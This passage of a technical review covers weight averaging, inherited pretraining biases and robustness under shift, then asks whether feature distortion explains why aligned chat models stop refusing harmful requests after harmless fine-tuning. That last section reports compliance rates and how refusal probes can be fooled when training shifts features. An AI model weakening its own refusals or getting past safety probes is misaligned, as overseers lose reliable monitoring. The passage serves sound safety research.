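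Ramé and colleagues also prove that variance grows as the test inputs become less similar to the training inputs, for networks that behave like linear functions of their weights. This may explain why averaging usually helps more under distribution shift. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, for instance, averaging 50 models added 0.9 points on ImageNet and 2.5 points under shift.

### Why a shared bias remains

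If every run learns the same spurious feature, averaging can't remove it, because f̄(x) depends on that feature too. Ramé and colleagues show this on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. In the hardest test, colour strongly predicts the label in training but indicates the wrong class for nine in ten test images. A single model got 10.3% right, an average of 20 models' weights got 10.6%, and an average of their outputs got 9.9%.

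These results are consistent with the theory of Lin and colleagues, in which averaging helps because the models' spurious features lead to different wrong answers. On ColoredMNIST, all the models rely on colour and make the same mistakes. Adding more runs of the same kind to the average therefore doesn't protect against a strong spurious feature in the fine-tuning data.

### Fewer runs, with the pretrained weights as an anchor

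Training dozens of models is expensive. Jang and colleagues' method, Model Stock, needs only two, because it also uses the pretrained weights w₀ to estimate the centre μ. In each layer, let θ be the angle between the two updates, w₁ − w₀ and w₂ − w₀. The merged weights are

w = t(w₁ + w₂)/2 + (1 − t)w₀, with t = 2cos θ/(1 + cos θ).

The formula for t follows from placing w₀ at the origin and assuming that each run is μ plus noise of length s, perpendicular to μ and to the other run's noise. Then w₁·w₂ = ‖μ‖² and ‖w₁‖² = ‖μ‖² + s², so cos θ = ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + s²). Averaging the two runs halves the squared length of the noise. The point closest to μ on the line from w₀ to their average therefore has t = ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + s²/2), which equals the formula above.

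If the updates are identical, t = 1 and the pretrained weights have no influence. When the updates are 60 degrees apart, t is two-thirds, and at 90 degrees it is zero. Model Stock is WiSE-FT applied to the average of two runs, with a separate α for each layer, set by the angle between the two updates in that layer. Jang and colleagues usually merge after every epoch and continue training from the result.

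| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Runs | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine-tuned model | 1 | 78.4 | 47.0 |
| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.8 | 52.1 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.4 | 50.8 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 79.9 | 51.0 |

Model Stock takes less compute than a model soup, but it can be less robust. With stronger augmentation, it reached 81.2% on ImageNet but only 48.7% under distribution shift, two points below a greedy soup from a larger sweep.

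Jang and colleagues attribute the method's success to being close to the centre, but their results suggest that this doesn't explain its OOD accuracy. When they merged only once, after training, going from two runs to three and then four brought the merged weights closer to the centre, but OOD accuracy fell from 50.4% to 50.2% and then 49.8%. The average of 50 runs, which defines the centre, got only 48.9%. The formula gives the pretrained model less weight as the number of runs increases, so that model's influence probably accounts for much of the robustness.

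*Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one fine-tuned model. It splits each layer's update into a few strong directions and many weak ones, then rescales the two parts separately. For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, removing the weak directions reduced both ID and OOD accuracy, even when the strong directions held 95% of the update's squared size. Rescaling recovered up to eight points of OOD accuracy in models that had lost a lot of robustness.

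### More diversity through other tasks

In *Model Ratatouille*, by contrast, Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) try to make the runs more diverse. They first fine-tune copies of a pretrained model on different auxiliary datasets. They then give every copy the same head, trained on the target task using the original model's frozen features, and fine-tune each copy on that task. Finally, they average the resulting weights. Some runs skip the auxiliary stage, so the original pretrained model is also among the starting points.

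On DomainBed, uniformly averaging 20 such runs gave 68.1% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for an ordinary soup. Most of the improvement came from two of the five datasets. If the auxiliary models are available online, the method requires no more training than an ordinary sweep.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much diversity among the averaged models matters. Jang and colleagues averaged 20 seeds for each of two hyperparameter settings. Interpolating between the two averages did not improve ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that soups mainly remove random noise and gain little from different settings. But Ramé and colleagues argue that diversity matters less for ID accuracy than for OOD accuracy. In their OOD tests on one DomainBed dataset, averages did best when about half the models had been trained on an auxiliary task. Diversity may therefore add little on ImageNet but still help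 under distribution shift.

### When averaging several models fails

High learning rates can break the linear mode connectivity that averaging relies on. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with AdamW and found that a learning rate of 0.0001 was already high enough to raise error along the line between the weights of a model trained at that rate and those of a model trained at a different rate. Greedy selection usually excludes models trained at such high rates.

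Averaging caused more serious problems for text classifiers. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five BERT and T5 language models on four tasks, 32 times each. No uniform soup beat the best single model, and averaging cut BERT-base's score on a test of grammaticality from 59.1 to zero. Greedy soups did no harm but often gave no improvement. Learning rates as high as 0.001 may be enough to explain the collapse.

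*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found another possible cause. BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, differing only in random seed, were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but formed two clusters. Models in one cluster relied on shared words, so they tended to accept that "the dog scared the cat" implies "the dog was scared by the cat". Models in the other were more sensitive to sentence structure. The loss stayed low between models in the same cluster but rose sharply between the clusters. Models trained to judge whether two questions are duplicates also formed clusters, and those well inside a cluster stayed there as training continued.

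Each of these runs had its own random head, which can make averaging harder. But if the heads were the only cause, models in the same cluster should have been disconnected too. Using different cues can therefore help when the models' outputs are averaged, but make it impossible to average their weights.

Connectivity can also fail after training on unusual auxiliary data. In model ratatouille, runs became disconnected when one auxiliary dataset was RxRx, a collection of medical images, and the target was camera-trap photographs or tumour images. Ramé and colleagues suggest that either the auxiliary or the target task has to resemble pretraining for runs to stay connected.

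The angle between two updates gives some warning that averaging may fail, but the evidence seems contradictory. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging helped more when the updates pointed in more different directions. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged all 2,415 pairs of 70 soup models with Model Stock's formula and found that well-aligned pairs did best, while many others lost both ID and OOD accuracy. However, Wortsman and colleagues left out high learning rates and compared each average with the mean accuracy of its two members, whereas Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used the harder test of comparing each merged model with its better member. A large angle may reflect useful diversity when both runs are good, but a problem when one has gone badly.

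Selecting which models to average by their ID accuracy can also reduce OOD accuracy. On DomainBed's camera-trap dataset, greedy selection lowered model ratatouille's OOD accuracy from 51.8% to 49.2% because it kept only a few runs and lost most of the diversity. With DiWA and a random head, however, greedy selection raised accuracy on the same dataset from 48.9% to 50.5% by excluding bad runs. ID accuracy is useful for excluding failed runs but is a poor guide to which good runs complement each other. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) instead uses a small validation set from the target distribution to select among mixtures of two fine-tuned models and the pretrained one. This avoids the problem but requires labelled data from the target distribution.

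### Checkpoint averaging in language models

Developers of large language models also average weights during pretraining, usually from successive checkpoints of a single run. They do this to reduce noise in the final weights, not to recover robustness lost in fine-tuning. The averaged models still need a shared training history. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), averaging the weights of independently pretrained models gave almost random performance on benchmarks, but in continued pretraining, averaging weights slightly outperformed averaging outputs.

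The simplest method takes the plain mean of the last n checkpoints, spaced τ steps apart:

θ̄ₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ θₜ₋ᵢτ, for i = 0, …, n − 1.

*Extra-Merge* (2026) reports a lower and steadier validation loss with this mean than with exponentially weighted averages. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that merging checkpoints from the stable phase of training improves performance and predicts the effect of annealing, the final stage in which the learning rate falls. Developers can therefore estimate a model's final performance before annealing it.

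The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released model that averages the last six pretraining checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on the recent ones. It reports that such averages were consistently better than any individual checkpoint. In DiWA's terms, checkpoints this close together have little locality error but high covariance, so averaging them should give a safe but limited gain.

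*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes several merges of late checkpoints, including uniform averages and a blend of the last two. None was consistently better than the best single checkpoint, so the developers kept the single checkpoint. They had merged the checkpoints after annealing, which may already have removed most of the noise that averaging would cancel.

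## When keeping pretrained features lowers accuracy under shift

Probing before fine-tuning, penalties, partial updates and weight averaging all keep a model close to its pretrained state, which helps only if the pretrained model does something better than the fine-tuned one. For example, weight averaging lowered CLIP's accuracy by 24 points on the tumour images of Camelyon17, where the zero-shot model was close to chance. A pretrained model can also be accurate overall but rely on a spurious feature, and preserving its features then preserves that reliance.

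### The linear example with bad features

In the earlier two-dimensional example of feature distortion, the pretrained features were perfect and fine-tuning distorted them. Suppose instead that pretraining produced B₀ = (1, 2)/√5 ≈ (0.45, 0.89), which gives the vertical direction twice as much weight as the horizontal one. As before, the true weights are (1, 1), and the only training input is (1, 0), with label 1.

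Probing requires v/√5 = 1, so v = √5 and vB₀ = (1, 2). The model predicts 2 for the unseen input (0, 1), whose true value is 1. LP-FT also predicts 2, because probing leaves no training error for fine-tuning to correct.

Full fine-tuning from v = 0 keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value of −1/5. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, which gives b₁⁴ − b₁²/5 − 1 = 0, so b₁ ≈ 1.05 and v ≈ 0.95. The prediction for (0, 1) is then 0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 0.85, which is nearly right even though fine-tuning distorted the features. The methods that preserved the features are wrong by a factor of two.

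| Pretrained features proportional to | LP and LP-FT: prediction for (0, 1) | FT from v = 0: prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.62 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0.85 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 0.93 |

Fine-tuning from zero always gives the smaller prediction, because b₁ grows. This reduces the error only if the pretrained features give the unseen direction too much weight, by more than about 28% in this example. If they give it too little, as in the top row, fine-tuning increases the error. The training data contain no information about (0, 1), so any improvement from fine-tuning comes from two errors happening to cancel. Kumar and colleagues allowed for such a cancellation in their lower bound but thought it unlikely.

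Keeping pretrained features is more likely to lower accuracy under shift if pretraining has learned a shortcut. Suppose the vertical direction is spurious, so the true weights are (1, 0). The correct prediction for (0, 1) is then 0, so probing's prediction of 2 and fine-tuning's prediction of 0.85 are both wrong, though fine-tuning's is closer. To correct the model, the training data must include the spurious direction, for example as a second example (0, 1) with label 0. Full fine-tuning can then shrink b₂ to zero and fit both examples. Probing can't fit both, because its one feature mixes the two directions. With its best head, 0.45, it predicts 0.2 for (1, 0) and 0.4 for (0, 1). LP-FT can still recover, because its fine-tuning stage can correct the error left by the probe.

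### Weak features and small shifts

The distortion theory requires good pretrained features and a large shift. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when either is missing. For weak features, they used MoCo-v1, an earlier version of the method that had pretrained their Living-17 network on unlabelled images. Its checkpoint was 10% less accurate on ImageNet than the later version's. On Living-17, fine-tuning then reached 96% accuracy in-distribution and 71% out-of-distribution, while linear probing reached 92% and 66%. With the better features, linear probing had led by more than four points out-of-distribution.

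CIFAR-10.1 is a small shift from CIFAR-10, and FT beat LP on it by almost ten points. Part of that gap was already present on CIFAR-10, but the shift widened it, lowering LP's accuracy by nine points and FT's by only five. LP-FT did slightly better than FT, so the harm came from leaving the features frozen, not from starting with a probed head.

In both cases LP was well behind FT on ID data, by 4 points on Living-17 and 5.5 on CIFAR-10. With the better features, the gap on Living-17 was only 0.6 points. A large ID deficit is a warning sign that is easy to check, but LP can still beat FT OOD despite one. The same CIFAR-10 probe beat FT on STL, a larger shift, and on FMoW LP was 7 points behind on ID data but ahead OOD.

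Ren and colleagues recommend a shorter probe when the features are good but not optimal, because it lets the features grow longer in roughly their original directions. This can separate overlapping classes without rearranging everything else. When the features are too specific to the pretraining data, they consider even a random head reasonable. That specificity may be why a long probe did so much harm when they moved from CIFAR-10 to flowers. They offer no way to tell in advance which case applies, and choosing the probe's length by ID validation accuracy finds the best length only for ID accuracy.

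### Biases inherited from pretraining

Weak features usually lower ID accuracy, but a bias may not. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) start from the same fact as the distortion theory, that fine-tuning a linear model changes nothing in directions orthogonal to the new data. Fine-tuning therefore preserves biases in those directions as well as good features.

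To test this in a deep network, they pasted a yellow square onto some of ImageNet's dog pictures and pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. They then adapted the network to several other datasets, none of which contained the square. Adding the square to a test image turned correct predictions into wrong ones more often than it did for a network pretrained on the unmodified images. This happened with frozen features and, to a lesser degree, after full fine-tuning. The share of dog pictures with a square had no clear effect on how much of the bias transferred.

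Salman and colleagues next put the square into the fine-tuning data at random, so that it no longer predicted any class. Full fine-tuning then removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely. The linear example with the added training input showed the same pattern.

More ordinary biases also survived:

- A network pretrained on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people, and cats never did, remained sensitive to people after fine-tuning on pictures without any.
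- A network that had learned to associate men with old age kept the association after fine-tuning on an age-balanced set of women. With frozen features, it kept it even when the new data also included a balanced set of men.
- ImageNet models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 changed their predictions when the researchers overlaid a chain-link pattern or a yellow circle, which are cues for ImageNet's fence and tennis-ball classes. Models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not.

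The last result is the most worrying in practice, because nobody planted or amplified the bias.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to classify gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and three others on attributes such as wearing a hat. They then fine-tuned all the weights to recognize 11 further attributes from 1,024 images each. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men. For seven attributes, the gender-pretrained network was no more biased than the most biased of the other three. It was more biased for the remaining four, which were earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

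In a regression over the attributes, inherited bias was greater when gender predicted the attribute more strongly in the fine-tuning data and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. More fine-tuning data reduced the bias, and the choice of pretrained network stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. When data were scarce, adjusting the data to move the correlation with gender from 20% to 30% (50% would be balanced) nearly halved the bias and kept the accuracy gained from pretraining.

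Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. That explains the results on balanced data, but Salman and colleagues also found inherited bias after full fine-tuning on data without people or without men. Those data contained no examples that contradicted the bias, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's data included both men and women. Overwriting a bias therefore seems to require both trainable features and examples that contradict it.

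### Backgrounds in CLIP

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that CLIP's robustness to sketches and paintings can't show that it has few such biases, because researchers designed the usual test sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They built CounterAnimal from about 13,000 recent wildlife photographs of 45 animals and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept the background on which one CLIP model did best and the one on which it did worst. That model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

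| CLIP model | Pretraining data | Common background (%) | Rarer background (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered for quality | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |

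Part of the 30-point drop comes from choosing the photographs with that same model, but the other models also lost accuracy. Larger models and better-filtered data reduced the drop, while more data alone did little. ImageNet models lost less than CLIP models with similar accuracy on the common backgrounds. This comparison needs caution because the selection works against CLIP models, just as ImageNet-A's selection works against ImageNet models.

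*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only reason for the drop on CounterAnimal, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that lower accuracy on a group of photographs doesn't prove that the model used their backgrounds. An animal on an unusual background may also be smaller or in an unusual pose. *From What to How* (2025), which looks for the internal components behind CLIP's predictions, reports that CLIP resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do, though it also documents cases where CLIP relies on them. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has weaknesses that ImageNet's variants don't reveal, but weaker evidence of how much CLIP's accuracy depends on backgrounds.

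Keeping the pretraining loss doesn't prevent a model from learning new shortcuts either. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on data with artificial spurious features, the contrastive loss made it no more robust than ordinary supervised training did. FLYP, which also fine-tunes with the contrastive loss, may therefore offer limited benefit on biased data.

### Failures of extrapolation and biased training data

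Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) give a more general account in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You*. They call a shift out-of-support if it brings inputs that could not reasonably have come from the fine-tuning distribution, such as night-time photographs for a model trained on daytime ones. A shift is in-support if it changes only how often each kind of input appears. Suppose 90% of the cats in the training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the test set reverses this. Every combination of animal and setting appears in training, but a model that relies on the setting will still fail.

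Their theorem concerns logistic regression on inputs that span only a subspace W of the input space, where the training loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from the weights w₀, with a suitable learning rate, ends at

ŵ = w\* + (the part of w₀ orthogonal to W).

The vector w\* lies in W and depends only on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining affects the result only through w₀, so it can change predictions only for inputs outside W. If the data in W favour a spurious feature, the model relies on that feature equally from every starting point.

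Deep networks behaved similarly in their experiments. They made four altered versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained vision transformer on each, using FT, LP-FT, and FT from the zero-shot head. Two of the shifts were in-support (a colour tint that predicted the class only in training, and a change in class frequencies), and the pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to them, whichever way they were fine-tuned. The other two were out-of-support (random tints unseen in training, and upside-down images), and the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to them.

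The division is less clean on real shifts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet from each shifted dataset, then used it to separate the shifted pictures that resemble ImageNet from those that don't. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, 55 pretrained models had much more effective robustness on the pictures unlike ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, the models had little effective robustness on either group, and none exceeded 1.8 points. Accuracy may be lower on ImageNet-V2 because its examples are harder rather than because it contains new kinds of pictures.

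One earlier result seems to contradict the rule. When Trivedi and colleagues paired pictures with digits that predicted the class, LP-FT relied on the digits far less than FT did, although such a bias is largely in-support. The theorem has a single best solution within W, but a deep network can often fit the same training data using either the picture or the digit, and its starting point may determine which it uses. A tint may be easier to read from pretrained features than a digit, which would reduce probing's advantage. Measuring how well a probe detects each cue could test this guess.

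If pretraining and de-biasing solve different problems, combining them should help. On FMoW, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 and then retrained its last layer on data balanced across regions. Either step alone gave some effective robustness, and both together gave the most. The two steps corrected mostly different images.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also showed that a de-biased dataset can be very small. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so models do badly on blond men. They took portraits of women, made a copy of each with the hair colour changed, and fine-tuned CLIP on only 64 images. The model was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and it generalized to men. Networks trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach comparable accuracy.

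Fine-tuning on Salman and colleagues' women-only dataset did not remove a bias about men. The crucial difference is probably the pretrained model, which they had deliberately trained to associate gender with the label. After fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, the model's behavior on cases the dataset omits still depends on pretraining, which is safe only if the pretrained model has no relevant bias in those cases.

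### Two medical studies with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether fine-tuning should change the features at all. The features of large encoders pretrained on tissue images reflect the scanner and staining method as well as the tissue. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten such encoders without labels to make them less sensitive to the scanner and staining method. They have not published the recipe.

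For one network, Phikon-v2, researchers grouped images from five Dutch hospitals by their features and measured how closely the groups matched the hospitals and the diagnoses, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. After fine-tuning, agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while agreement with whether the tissue contained a metastasis rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had contributed fine-tuning data, so the change generalized to new hospitals.

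Across all ten networks, an index of how much tissue type outweighs hospital among similar images rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The networks also improved on average at predicting gene activity and at diagnostic tasks, with a few exceptions. But Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that this index of the features doesn't directly measure accuracy on a particular task at a new hospital.

Fine-tuning changed the network's intermediate features as well as its final ones. When the researchers matched images of the same tissue across scanners, the fine-tuned encoder reached a given level of accuracy about eight blocks earlier than the original. Features from different scanners looked like shifted copies of one another, so subtracting an offset from the final features might help, but the researchers conclude that correcting only those features would remove only part of the problem.

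MedSAM outlines whatever lies inside a box drawn on a medical image. Its encoder computes features, and its decoder turns them into an outline. In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MedSAM on skin photographs in six ways and tested it on skin photographs from another source, on breast ultrasound and on mammograms. The table shows the change in Dice score from zero-shot MedSAM. The Dice score measures overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompt tuning adds trainable inputs to the encoder and trains the decoder.

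| Method | Skin, ID | Skin, other source | Ultrasound and mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |
| LoRA in the encoder only | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Decoder only | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
| Prompt tuning, every block | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.154 |
| Prompt tuning, input only | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.172 |
| LoRA in encoder and decoder | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |

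No method improved on the original model for ultrasound images or mammograms. Training with randomly enlarged boxes, to build robustness to imprecise boxes, raised the scores of all six methods on skin images but lowered them on the other two kinds.

Haralovic and colleagues compared each layer's features with those of zero-shot MedSAM. On ultrasound and mammograms, the change in Dice score correlated strongly with similarity in the decoder (0.73) but not with similarity in the encoder (0.09). They conclude that drift in the decoder harms generalization and that the encoder can change more safely.

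The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A decoder that computes the same features as before draws the same outlines and gets the same score, so some correlation is automatic when most changes lower the score. The measurements also share images and models, as Haralovic and colleagues note. Full fine-tuning trained about 20 times as many weights as any other method and lost the least, but its learning rate was a tenth of that used for LoRA and prompt tuning, which alone might explain much of the ranking.

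The two studies are compatible because their fine-tuning changed different things. In the pathology study, it targeted a nuisance that is irrelevant at every hospital, and the test images were still stained tissue, so removing the nuisance on some scanners could help on others. MedSAM's fine-tuning data contained only skin images, which gave no information about how to handle ultrasound, and the original model already handled ultrasound better than any adapted version. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' terms, MedSAM had to extrapolate, and only its pretraining could help.

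### Conditions for preserving or overwriting

These results suggest four measurements to make before choosing a method.

| Measurement | Preserve if | Overwrite if |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy of a linear probe compared with FT | The probe is about as accurate | The probe is several points worse and the expected shift is small |
| Accuracy of the zero-shot or probed model on a small labelled sample of shifted data | It beats the fine-tuned model | It is near chance or well below the fine-tuned model |
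| Change in predictions when only a nuisance changes, such as the background or scanner | Predictions stay the same | Predictions often change |
| Whether the fine-tuning data vary that nuisance independently of the label | They don't, and the pretrained model ignores the nuisance | They do, and the pretrained model relies on it |

If the pretrained model relies on a nuisance variable that never varies in the fine-tuning data, neither preserving its features nor full fine-tuning will reliably help. Preserving the features keeps the bias, and full fine-tuning can't reliably correct it because the data contain no counterexamples. The remedy is to collect a few counterexamples, or create them by editing existing examples, and then leave the feature extractor trainable.

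A model can also have some pretrained features that help under shift and others that hurt. CLIP recognizes sketches better before fine-tuning than after it, but it may also rely on snow to recognize polar bears. A penalty or an average of weights affects both, so balanced fine-tuning data are a more precise way to remove the reliance on snow. The FMoW experiment supports combining pretrained features with balanced data, but only for one model and one dataset. A stronger test would vary the quality of the features, the bias in the fine-tuning data and the size of the shift separately, and check whether the measurements predict which method works best.

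## Whether feature distortion explains the loss of safety behaviour in language models

After pretraining, developers train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, a stage called alignment. Their customers often fine-tune the aligned model on their own data, such as dialogues or database queries. Even when this data is harmless, the model often stops refusing harmful requests. CLIP similarly gets worse at recognizing sketches after fine-tuning on photographs, so the same mechanism might cause both losses.

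### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gave an early demonstration of this loss. The researchers trained two chat models for one epoch on Alpaca or Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Training on Alpaca raised the average score from 1.29 to 2.47 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 1.05 to 1.79 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dolly caused somewhat smaller increases.

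Later studies often report the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2 and Gemma. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 on the same 330 requests, but used a different language model to judge the responses.

| Model | Harmless training data | Complied before (%) | Complied after (%) |
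|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogue summaries | 1.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | School mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Dialogue summaries | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3 | 63.6 |
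| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 7.3 | 9.1 |

Fine-tuning removes anywhere from almost none to most of a model's refusals, depending on the model, the data and the training method. The largest losses also reflect general damage to the model. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. LoRA on 5,000 examples better isolates the loss of safety, because compliance rose by almost 39 points while MMLU fell by only three.

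Newer and larger models are affected too. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a 2025 model that scored 1.24 out of 5 for harmfulness before fine-tuning. The score rose to 2.15 after training on dialogue summaries, 2.92 after 100 random Alpaca examples and 3.42 after 100 school mathematics problems. For Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics was the least damaging of the three, raising the score from 1.11 to 1.38. The damage therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that training on Dolly substantially increased harmfulness in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

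Comparisons of published medical models with general-purpose ones are less consistent. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations in Japanese, the safety score was 5.60 for Qwen3-8B and 4.50 for a medical model fine-tuned from it. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports unsafe responses to 1.6% of high-risk medical queries for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 61.2% for a medical model called UltraMedical, and only 4.8% for another medical version. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved in UltraMedical and declined in three other medical families. These comparisons measure a loss of safety only if the medical model was fine-tuned from the aligned model it is compared with.

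The scoring method also affects how large the loss of safety behaviour appears. Some studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, whose style has changed, and so exaggerates the loss. The results in the table avoid this problem because language-model judges scored the responses. However, the models tested were small and medium-sized open models, and the effect may differ in the much larger models that companies offer in late 2026.

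### Which premises carry over

In the distortion theory, a poor starting head, such as a random one, forces the features to change. This mechanism is absent in chat models because fine-tuning still trains them to predict text, so it keeps the existing last layer, which turns features into probabilities for the next token. Fine-tuning can still cause damage without a poor starting head, since Hwang and colleagues' image networks also had trained heads and lost much of their robustness.

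The CLIP case also differs because its sketches and photographs belong to the same classification task, whereas refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour from summarizing a dialogue. Losing the refusal behaviour is therefore closer to forgetting than to a drop in accuracy under distribution shift.

If training leaves the last layer frozen, as LoRA often does, the linear theory predicts that the model's outputs won't change for inputs outside the training span, because neither their features nor the last layer changes. Harmful requests lie at least partly within that span, though, because they share their language, format and much of their content with harmless ones.

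An invented example shows how this overlap can remove refusals. Suppose a model computes a refusal score and refuses whenever the score is positive. Every request contributes −1, and harmful content adds 2.

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −1, complies | −1 + 2 = +1, refuses |
| After fine-tuning | −3, complies | −3 + 2 = −1, complies |

The fine-tuning data contain only harmless requests with helpful answers. Training on them lowers the contribution of every request from −1 to −3 and leaves the contribution of harmful content at 2. The model is as sensitive to harm as before, but it no longer refuses harmful requests. Uneven change can thus cause the failure without changing the head, and this part of the distortion account could apply to language models.

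### Evidence that the features change

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, tested whether fine-tuning changes the features of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained a linear probe on each layer of the original model to separate harmful requests paired with safe answers from harmless exchanges. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA and applied the same probes to its new features. The probes' accuracy fell by more than ten points at every layer. They conclude that the changed features no longer activate the model's safety mechanism.

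Their theoretical explanation assumes that part of each weight matrix, W_S, responds most strongly to harmful prompts. If harmless prompts also activate W_S, the training gradient is generally not orthogonal to it, so training on them alters it. In the linear distortion theory, by contrast, the damage arises outside the training span. The probes also don't show whether harmful exchanges changed more than harmless ones, which a test of uneven change would need.

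*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) measured how fine-tuning changes the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activity that strongly influences whether it refuses. Over ten epochs of training on reasoning problems and general dialogue, this direction rotated away from its original position in all three models tested, and it rotated most during the first epoch. The paper suggests only tentatively that the rotation contributes to the loss of safety.

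### Lost features and moved features

A probe trained on the original model can fail after fine-tuning either because the information about harm was erased or because it moved to where the old probe no longer detects it correctly. Refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model distinguishes the two cases. In the invented example, the old threshold of 0 classifies both requests as harmless after fine-tuning, but a new threshold of −2 separates them. Li and colleagues didn't refit their probes, so their result fits either case.

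Probes can still separate harmful from harmless requests after a harsher kind of training, fine-tuning on harmful data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined three code models that had lost most of their refusals after such training. New probes on the late layers separated the two kinds of request with an AUC above 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a probe from the original model still ranked most prompts correctly after harmful training, although its threshold often no longer fitted.

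*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) depicts the same kind of shift. The points for harmful and harmless text stay apart, but both groups shift in the same direction, which moves the harmful points to the safe side of the old probe's boundary. That model was trained against the probe, so the result illustrates how a fixed probe can fail but is not evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

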